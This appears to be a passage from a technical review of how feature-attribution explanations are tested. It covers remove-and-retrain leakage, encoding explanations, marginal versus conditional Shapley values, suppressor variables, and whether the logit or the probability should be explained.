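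But all 16 features shared a source of noise. A least-squares model generally gives weight to the uninformative features, because it can use them to cancel the noise in the informative ones. The original model relies on them, so removing them damages it. The ranking was therefore the worst possible for finding information about the label, but not necessarily for describing the model.

Hama and colleagues ran a small ROAR analysis on their house-price and electron-collision data, using only Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients to limit computation. They replaced the top-rated features with averages, or with the most common value for discrete features, then retrained the network and measured its error on held-out data. The error rose almost linearly as they removed more features, so removing features rated important increased it about as much as removing the others. As a control, they also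 ranked features by signed attribution. This did almost as well as ranking by absolute size, although it should have done worse, because accuracy depends on how much a feature matters, not on whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

Hama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Both methods may fail to find the features that matter for accuracy, or combinations of the remaining features may substitute for most of those removed. The second explanation would fit their earlier results, in which both methods clearly beat random ordering on the original models. They add that ROAR measures a model's accuracy over a dataset, whereas their insertion and deletion tests concern individual predictions, so the numbers are not comparable.

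### When the mask gives away the answer

Retraining creates another problem because the model can learn from the position of the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR greys it out. The grey patch still shows where the object was, so the retrained model stays accurate and the good attribution gets a bad result.

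Rong and colleagues found that this leak can be very large. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network on the masks alone, which record the positions of the pixels an attribution method selected but not their colours. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

They separate the leak from the information in the pixels with an identity:

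I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. I is *mutual information*, which is how much one quantity reveals about another, and a vertical bar means "given". The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is how much the altered image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask, which is the quantity the test should measure. The second is how much the mask reveals about the class. The third is how much the mask would still reveal about the class to someone who has seen the altered image.

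With a flat grey fill, anyone can see from the image which pixels were masked, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the leak. In the left-or-right example, if the mask covers the object completely, the pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit, which is enough to identify the class every time.

Rong and colleagues' method, *remove and debias* (ROAD), therefore fills in missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a model cannot learn to recognise the averages.

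They ranked eight attribution methods with each fill. The table shows the rank correlations between versions of the test, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Rankings compared | Flat fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
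| With and without retraining, lowest-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings with the new fill. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. It also means the test runs on the original model again, which for most explanatory targets matters more than the time saved.

The agreement between the two removal orders is weaker evidence for ROAD, because the orders can disagree for good reasons when features interact. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours can also leave evidence in the image, as the average-colour fill did in the photograph of the Eskimo dog.

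The same leak could have helped flatten Hama and colleagues' curves. The overwritten features differed between houses and between collisions, so a retrained network might have learned something from which values were missing.

### A preference for solid shapes

Song, Cha and Seo found that ROAR results also depend on the shape of the removed region (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023, updated for a 2026 workshop). They compared removing randomly scattered pixels from bird photographs with removing one random rectangle, neither of which uses the model. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

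| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR than the scattered pixels, although neither attribution contains any information about the model. This is because removing a rectangle can remove a whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves nearby ones that show much the same thing.

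Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps without using the photographs or the model. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, so they are not independent experiments, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

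They also give an example with two features, where the label always equals x₁ and x₂ is an unrelated coin flip. Depending on the model, some attributions rank x₁ first and others rank x₂ first. Replacing them all with an attribution that always ranks x₁ first, whatever the model does, discards all information about the model. It still improves the ROAR result, because ROAR then always removes the feature that predicts the label.

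This casts some doubt on ROAR's best-known result, that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad outperformed the other methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. The two may have identified the important regions better, but they may also have benefited from the shape of what they removed.

### Explanations that encode the answer

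Leakage makes a good attribution look bad when the evaluator is given what is left after removal, but it can make a bad attribution look good when the evaluator is given only the selected features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together, one to select features and one to predict the label from the selection. One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its second network identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel cannot show which digit someone wrote. The first network had classified the digit and encoded it in the position of the selected pixel, and the second had learned to decode that position.

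Jethani and colleagues propose an evaluator, EVAL-X, that cannot learn such a code. They train it on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the input's content, so which features are hidden carries no information about the label. EVAL-X identified the digit from L2X's single pixel 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. An evaluator retrained on L2X's own selections, as in ROAR, could have learned the code.

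Random masks do not remove the problem completely. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call an explanation *encoding* if the choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the features' values give. They imagine an explanation that shows a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Anyone who knows this rule can tell whether pneumonia is likely from which feature is shown, although neither height nor hair colour has anything to do with pneumonia.

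A less obvious case uses three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time. If c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. The encoding explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. Someone who sees only the value of a, without knowing why it was chosen, should expect it to match the label 70% of the time, the average of 90% when c is 1 and 50% when c is 0. But when the explanation selects a, a matches the label 90% of the time.

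EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability that the evaluator gives to the true label. For an ideal evaluator, the scores are:

| Features shown | Evaluator's confidence | How often it is right | Average log-probability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| Always a | 70% | 70% | −0.61 |
| a or b, depending on c | 70% | 90% | −0.44 |
| a, b and c | 90% | 90% | −0.33 |

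An explanation that shows all three features hides nothing and scores highest. But among explanations that show only one feature, the encoding explanation scores highest. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an encoding explanation never gets the best possible EVAL-X score but can still score higher than a non-encoding one. Their own score, STRIPE-X, always ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. It uses a direct measure of how much the selection reveals about the label once the values are known.

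ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible score because the label can be predicted only at chance once the selected coin is removed. That score is defensible if the explanation is taken to mean only that the selected coin was necessary, but misleading if readers think the coin was all that mattered, since c determined which coin to use. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death, so an explanation that shows only the scan omits the reason it was relevant.

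### Training on random masks

Hase and colleagues train the model on randomly masked text by adding to each batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This method, which they call *counterfactual training*, lowers accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raises accuracy on text with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminates the differences between replacement rules, which suggests that much of the disagreement between rules on ordinary models came from the inputs being unfamiliar.

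Counterfactual training can change which attribution method scores better. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. They measured sufficiency on a percentage scale where lower is better. Anchors did better with ordinary models (11.9 versus 20.0 for LIME), but LIME did better with counterfactually trained models (27.1 versus 31.0 for Anchors).

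Scores were often worse after counterfactual training. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a random search for the most damaging words to remove scored 55.8 for comprehensiveness on the ordinary models and 31.6 on the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues argue that this is because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original scores came from random initialisation in particular, and Hase and colleagues don't claim that their training removes its influence entirely.

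A developer who plans to explain a model can train it this way before releasing it, and the attributions then describe the model that people use. For a model already in use, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, offer an alternative:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. Take the features that an attribution rates highest, and remove a random selection of them, never exceeding that share.
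3. Record how much the copy's accuracy falls, and average over many random selections.

The masks in the first step don't depend on any attribution, so the copy can't learn an attribution method's code. The limit in the second step keeps the test inputs similar to the fine-tuning inputs. The same copy works for every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

To check whether the test works, Zheng and colleagues needed attributions whose correct ranking they knew. They took maps from an established method and replaced increasing proportions of them with noise, assuming that more noise means a worse attribution. The table shows how well each test recovered the correct order when it removed the top-rated pixels from two collections of small photographs. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 means exactly the reverse.

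| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Partial random removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the attributions almost exactly backwards, which Zheng and colleagues explain by leakage and possibly by training that did not converge. Plain removal also ranked them poorly. But all four tests ranked the attributions correctly in all three cases when they kept the top-rated pixels and removed the rest. On short film reviews, plain removal was also correct, whether it removed the top-rated parts of the input or kept only those. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore invalidate a deletion test's results, but they don't always.

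This is an easier task than most real comparisons, because a map that is mostly noise should be easy to tell from a clean one. F-Fidelity also shares some of ROAR's difficulty with duplicate features. If a model uses x₁ and ignores its copy x₂, fine-tuning with random gaps can make the new version use x₂ whenever x₁ is missing. Removing x₁ then reduces the new version's performance only slightly, although the original model would fail without it.

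## Correlated features: explaining the model or the data

A model can ignore a feature that still helps to forecast its predictions. The bicycle workshop's model, for example, ignores the number of invoices for frames. A tester who deletes the number of frames therefore has to decide whether to replace it with any number the workshop has ever had, or only with one that fits the invoices.

*Marginal replacement* draws the removed features without regard to the ones that remain. *Conditional replacement* draws only values that are likely given the ones that remain. If S is the set of features that remain and R the set removed, the score after removal is:

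marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S are the values that stay fixed, X_R are the random replacement values, and E is the average over many draws. The two rules give the same result if the features are independent. Researchers also call the rules interventional and observational, or off-manifold and on-manifold, where the manifold is the region where real data lie. A fixed replacement value, such as a black pixel, also does not depend on the remaining features.

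### Two sets of attributions for one model

Suppose the model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. For the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1.

With nothing known, the score is 0 under either rule, and with x₁ known it is 1. The rules differ when only x₂ is known. Marginal replacement gives x₁ its overall average, 0. Conditional replacement gives it 0.9, its average among cases where x₂ is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives these Shapley values:

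marginal: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55, and φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

Both attributions rank x₁ first, so the area under a deletion curve cannot distinguish them, but the sizes of the attributions can. Removing x₁ alone lowers the score by 1 under marginal replacement and by 0.1 under conditional replacement. Removing x₂ alone does not change the score under either. The table shows each attribution's mean squared error in predicting these changes in score.

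| Attribution | Test uses marginal replacement | Test uses conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (1, 0) | 0 | 0.41 |
| Conditional (0.55, 0.45) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each attribution has the smaller error when the test uses that attribution's rule for removing features, although the conditional values do not exactly predict the effect of removing a single feature under either rule.

At other inputs the rankings differ too. At (0.5, 1), which is an ordinary case for this distribution, the marginal values are 0.5 and 0, and the conditional values are 0.05 and 0.45. The conditional attribution now ranks the unused feature first. The ordinary deletion test gives:

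| Replacement in the test | x₁ first (marginal ranking) | Area | x₂ first (conditional ranking) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 |
| Conditional | 0.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.575 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 |

Each ranking gets the better result under the rule that produced it. Under conditional replacement, removing x₁ even raises the score, because the expected value of x₁ given x₂ = 1 is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

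Conditional replacement also creates interactions that are not in the model. At (1, 1), either feature alone gives a score of at least 0.9 and both together give 1, much like an OR, although the formula contains only x₁. A linear model is therefore no longer additive under this rule, so one ranking is no longer guaranteed to be best for both deletion and insertion.

### The case for changing the inputs freely

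Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal replacement is the right rule. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number entered into the model. A patient's age and blood pressure are related, but a tester can enter a different age without changing the blood pressure. They treat the inputs as the causes of the output, so an attribution should describe how the output changes when someone sets some inputs and leaves the others as they were.

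Observing that x₂ is 1 is evidence that x₁ is high, but setting x₂ to 1 in the model's input provides no evidence about x₁. The other inputs therefore keep their usual distribution, which gives the marginal formula. This argument concerns only the model's inputs and output, so it does not require knowing how the features affect one another in the world.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula and approximated it with the marginal one only because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal formula is the right definition, and they warned other researchers against "improving" the approximation. Usage is still unsettled. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases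 of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, default to the marginal one.

Janzing and colleagues' experiments add little to the argument. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with what they took to be the correct answer for linear models, each feature's weight times its difference from its average. The marginal values came much closer. But that expression is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so only estimation error could have kept the marginal values from matching it.

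In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) base their argument on an axiom called *Dummy*, which requires that a feature the model never uses get an attribution of zero. Conditional Shapley values violate this axiom. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had a weight of zero, but all seven received nonzero conditional attributions. Someone using these attributions to check that a model ignores a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

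Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If every value in an input is unique in the dataset, fixing any one feature leaves a single matching row, the input itself. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Averaging over rows that nearly match helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

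### The case for realistic inputs

Marginal replacement combines values from different cases, and the model may never have trained on anything like the resulting input. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ would make identical predictions on all real data, but marginal attribution would give all the credit to x₁ for the first model and to x₂ for the second.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, showed that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values can matter in practice. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal Shapley values for sex, combined over the whole dataset, fell to zero, while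 the conditional values were similar for the two networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide a bias.

The zero is nevertheless accurate about how the second network uses the sex column. An engineer can use it to tell whether deleting the column would change anything, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still vary with sex through other columns, such as occupation.

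Their outlier experiment is harder to answer in this way. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier correctly, so its explanations should have given those five features the largest attributions. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal replacement was itself creating the kind of outlier the detector was meant to identify, because combining two ordinary points with different hidden values produces one.

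Covert and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the same rule. If v(S) is meant as the model's prediction given only the features in S, conditional replacement is the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability. In the correlated pair, someone who knows only that x₂ is 1 should expect a score of 0.9, and answering 0 would ignore what they know. Janzing and colleagues could accept this, because they interpret v(S) as the result of an intervention rather than as anyone's expectation.

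Frye and colleagues also showed that, with conditional replacement, a model's score approaches the probability of the label given the features in S as the model approaches the true probability of each label. In that limit, the score no longer depends on the model, and the attribution describes how informative the features are. They confirmed this on a survey of drug use, where the conditional values of one model agreed with the gains in accuracy from retraining on every subset of the features.

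In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) go further and count an attribution as valid only if it comes from unaltered data. Their method compares how common a feature's value is among inputs the classifier puts in the predicted class with how common it is among the rest. It never runs the classifier on an altered input, so it would credit x₂ in the correlated pair, because high values of x₂ accompany high predictions. Li and Ting grant that methods using artificial inputs have a different aim, to understand the model over all possible inputs, but they think few applications need this.

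*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates attributions for company models that outsiders cannot run, using only recorded inputs and predictions. Different models can make the same predictions and have different Shapley values. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim to describe the data rather than the model, which they consider the only coherent target in that situation.

### A loan model and a search for genes

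Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both rules are sound and that the choice between them should depend on the application. They support this with two experiments.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether an applicant would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The conditional ranking gave credit to correlated features that the model hardly used, so changing them had little effect on the prediction.

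This is a deletion test with average values as replacements. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so the marginal Shapley value of a feature is exactly how far the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. No other ranking could therefore have done better than the marginal one on this test. The experiment is still a fair illustration, because the bank's model decides the application, but it is not independent evidence for marginal replacement.

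The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that gives most features a weight of zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both included more than a random ordering.

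A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. If it ignores the gene that has the real effect, that gene's marginal value is zero. This describes the model correctly but doesn't help a biologist find the gene. Conditional values share the credit across the group, including genes that have no effect, so the resulting list is a set of candidates for further testing.

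The first experiment thus measured how far a model's output moved, and the second measured how many causes of a simulated outcome the ranking identified. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso in the second experiment with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, marginal values identified about as many true genes as conditional values had. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. They conclude that describing the model is the better aim for most uses of explainable AI.

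The difference may not show in less controlled comparisons. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value on five datasets about financial and medical risk. Marginal and conditional values both averaged 0.16 on deletion, where lower is better. On insertion, marginal values scored 0.75 and conditional values 0.77, with variation of about 0.1 on the tests. The conditional values were approximations that often failed to identify the same top feature as a slower calculation, which may have made any difference harder to detect.

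They also had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with and without the explanations. Over 3,735 reviews, no version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. Conditional explanations raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%, while the smaller increase with marginal explanations could have been due to chance.

### Attempts at a middle position

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the idea of setting inputs but discard results that are too unrealistic. (Blöbaum and Minorics had also written the paper with Janzing.) Their rule is:

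v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

The term "do" means that someone sets the features in S, and Z is a region that contains nearly all real data. In a test on the model f = x₁, with a correlation of 0.85 between x₁ and x₂, conditional values rated the unused feature x₂ above x₁ for more than 30% of inputs, and the restricted values did so for 4%. The model was then changed so that x₂ had a large effect, but only outside Z. Without the restriction, x₂ ranked first for more than half of the inputs, compared with about 10% when the restriction was applied.

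If the region Z is large, the attributions are nearly the marginal values, but Z includes strange inputs. Shrinking Z excludes those inputs but lets correlations affect the attributions again. A deletion test could use the same restriction, but its result would then depend on where the tester drew the boundary.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that rare inputs have little influence. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. Their counterexample has two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output exactly, so x₁ gets an attribution of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

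Two other proposals use knowledge about how the features are related. *RelShap* (2026) fills in a removed feature's exact value if the remaining features determine it, as a date of birth determines an age, and otherwise uses marginal replacement. For a linear model with two features, this moves half of the determined feature's credit to the feature that determines it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers interventions in the world instead of in the input fields. In the correlated pair, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises x₁ to 0.9 on average, and the attributions are 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and the attributions are 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.9 in all three cases, so the data alone can't show which attributions are correct.

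### Useful features that are unrelated to the outcome

Conditional replacement does not guarantee that highly rated features are associated with the outcome. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a model that detects epilepsy from a brain region with seizure activity and from a second probe that records only noise. In the simplest version:

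x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

f = x₁ − x₂ = signal

The model needs x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁, although x₂ on its own carries no information about the signal. Such a feature is called a *suppressor variable*. The uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data were suppressor variables.

Suppose the signal and the noise are independent standard normal variables, and that in one case the signal is 1 and the noise is −1. Then x₁ is 0, x₂ is −1 and the score is 1. Replacing x₁ with its average of 0 doesn't change the score, but replacing x₂ with its average lowers it to 0. The marginal Shapley values are therefore 0 and 1, so the feature that is unrelated to the outcome gets all the credit. The conditional values are 0.5 each, because x₂ doesn't help predict the score on its own but helps a lot once x₁ is known.

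The deletion test correctly shows that this model's output depends on x₂, but the same result would badly mislead a researcher looking for signs of epilepsy. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the opposite mistake, in which a doctor sees a high rating for a feature known to be unrelated to the disease and wrongly loses trust in a sound model. The paper adds that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

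Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard suppressors as evidence of a general failure of attribution methods. They want these methods to have the *statistical association property*, meaning that any feature with nonzero importance is statistically associated with the real outcome. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP lack it. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and attribution methods then assign importance to age.

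Haufe and colleagues argue that deletion tests cannot expose this flaw because they share it. Removing a suppressor makes the model's predictions worse, so an attribution that rates the suppressor highly looks faithful. They conclude that faithfulness is not enough for checking data, making scientific discoveries or choosing what to change in the world, and that researchers should define the question formally before designing a method or a test.

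They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. If the noise in the epilepsy example rises by 1, both x₁ and x₂ rise by 1 and the output stays the same. A deletion test changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, which never happens in these data. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between the world and the input fields explains the disagreement. Changing the number in the second field alone changes the output, even though changing the noise in the brain recording does not.

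The reply to Haufe and colleagues is that explaining the model faithfully is a different aim from explaining the data, and they accept much of this argument. They write that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses and drop the rest, and that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators. The developer's list would include suppressors such as the second probe in the epilepsy example, because the model would fail if someone unplugged it. Haufe and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to people who run a deletion test and then draw conclusions about the disease.

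The association property is also too strict for some interactions. If a label is positive when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone is associated with the label, although together they determine it. Under Haufe and colleagues' definition of the property, neither coin could receive any importance.

Haufe and two colleagues who worked with him on the epilepsy example propose a method to reduce the credit suppressors get. For a linear model, it rates each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0. For other models, Gjølbye and colleagues do the same with a linear approximation near the input. They use the model's output instead of the true label because covariance with the label would describe the task rather than the model.

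In the epilepsy example, a deletion test that replaces features with their average values gives this attribution the worst possible result. Removing x₁ first produces the curve 1, 1, 0, with an area of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for removing x₂ first. The attribution is still correct that x₁ carries the signal, even though, as the test shows, replacing x₁ would not have changed this prediction.

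## Which output is being explained

Even when an attribution is meant to describe the model rather than the data, someone still has to say which of the model's outputs it explains. A regression model usually has only one. A classifier computes a logit z for every class and converts the logits into probabilities p with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

A tester can record the logit, the probability, the margin of one class over another, or just whether the decision changes. These measures can rank the same features differently.

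Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 5 for "dog", 4 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat". The animal's fur adds 3 to both the dog logit and the wolf logit, and its collar adds 1 to the dog logit only.

| Score | Original | Without fur | Without collar | Feature that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 5 | 2 | 4 | Fur |
| Dog probability | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Collar |
| Dog logit minus wolf logit | 1 | 1 | 0 | Collar |
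| Is the dog probability at least 0.6? | Yes | Yes | No | Collar |

The "dog" logit is the right score for finding out what the model counts as evidence for "dog", even if that evidence also supports other classes. The probability shows how confident the model is in "dog" given the alternatives. Removing the fur hardly changes the probability, because the "wolf" logit falls as much as the "dog" logit. The difference between these two logits, or *margin*, is the right score for explaining why the model chose "dog" rather than "wolf", and removing the fur does not change it at all.

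The last row is for someone who acts on the prediction and wants to know what would have changed the decision. The result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, removing either feature would reverse the decision. At 0.45, removing only one would not reverse it, but removing both would, because the probability would fall to 0.42.

The choice of score also determines which ranking wins a deletion test, where a lower area is better. If the tester records the logit, removing the fur first gives an area of 2.5 and removing the collar first gives 3.5, so the fur-first ranking wins. If the tester records the probability, the areas are 0.62 and 0.54, so the collar-first ranking wins. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) proposes stating which score an attribution explains and testing the attribution on that score. This rule applies equally well to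 classifiers.

### What each score leaves out

Adding the same amount to every logit changes none of the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two networks can therefore make identical predictions and have very different logit gradients. The gradient of a probability depends only on differences between logits:

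∂p_c/∂x = p_c × Σₖ≠c p_k × (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_k/∂x)

The formula weights each rival class k by its probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relationship for Grad-CAM maps. In the example, the formula gives the fur 0.73 × 0.005 × 3, or about 0.01, and the collar 0.73 × (0.27 + 0.005) × 1, or about 0.20. The collar therefore looks 18 times as important as the fur, but deleting the collar lowers the probability only about four times as much as deleting the fur. The ratios differ because the gradient uses the cat's current probability of 0.005, but removing the fur raises that probability to 0.09.

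Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed how badly explaining the logit instead of the probability can distort a map. They took a standard image classifier, VGG19, and added the same term to all its logits, which left the probabilities unchanged. The term depended on the top left corner of the image. Grad-CAM maps for the soccer ball class still highlighted the ball when computed from the probability, but highlighted the corner when computed from the logit. A deletion test that recorded the logit might well give the distorted map a good score, because the altered logit does depend on the corner.

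Language models have a similar problem. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that the raw logit of GPT-2's chosen word is around −100, so a method that divides this number among the input words is mostly dividing up an arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary before calculating attributions, and records probabilities in its test. Subtracting the average removes the offset but doesn't give the same ranking as the probability. In the dog example, the centred dog logit falls from 2 to 1 without the fur and to 1.33 without the collar, so the fur still comes first. The probability gives a different ranking because it compares "dog" mainly with "wolf", whereas centring compares it with the average class.

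Probabilities, however, barely move when the model is nearly certain. If the dog logit were 12, removing a feature that added 3 to that logit and nothing to the others would lower the dog probability only from 0.9997 to 0.993. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they therefore think that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, because it relies on the gradient at a single point. The log odds of "dog" against all other classes avoid both problems, since the offset cancels out and the score has no ceiling.

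In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated an earlier study of these differences. They changed photographs slightly in the direction of each of four gradient maps and recorded the effect on nine classifiers. Following the plain logit gradient, or that gradient minus the average gradient of the other classes, mainly raised the logit. Subtracting the gradient of the strongest competing class, or the gradients of all competing classes weighted by their probabilities, raised the probability and the accuracy instead.

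Eriksson and colleagues also used photographs of birds for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They kept the regions that Grad-CAM rated as evidence for the second species and blurred the rest. The second species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with logit maps and to 0.76 with probability maps. When the second species had a probability below 10%, keeping the evidence for the top species gave almost the same result with either kind of map (0.981 and 0.979). They remark that the advantage of probability maps was to be expected, because the test recorded probabilities.

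Using the wrong output doesn't always change the ranking of methods. When *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) switched its method from probabilities to logits, the method's insertion-minus-deletion score fell in all nine settings, by 0.13 on average, but the order of the methods stayed the same. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) examines models that need a further step to turn their raw outputs into a prediction. A map of one raw output can still pick out pixels that change the final prediction, especially if several raw outputs depend on the same features. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the intended output.

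### Dog rather than what?

A margin requires choosing a rival class, and that choice can change which feature matters most. In the example, the lead of "dog" over "cat" falls from 5 to 2 without the fur and to 4 without the collar. The fur now matters most, though it was irrelevant to the choice between dog and wolf. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may ask about a group of classes, such as why the model predicted a dog of any breed. If "dog" and "wolf" form one group, their combined probability falls from 0.995 to 0.91 without the fur, but only to 0.99 without the collar.

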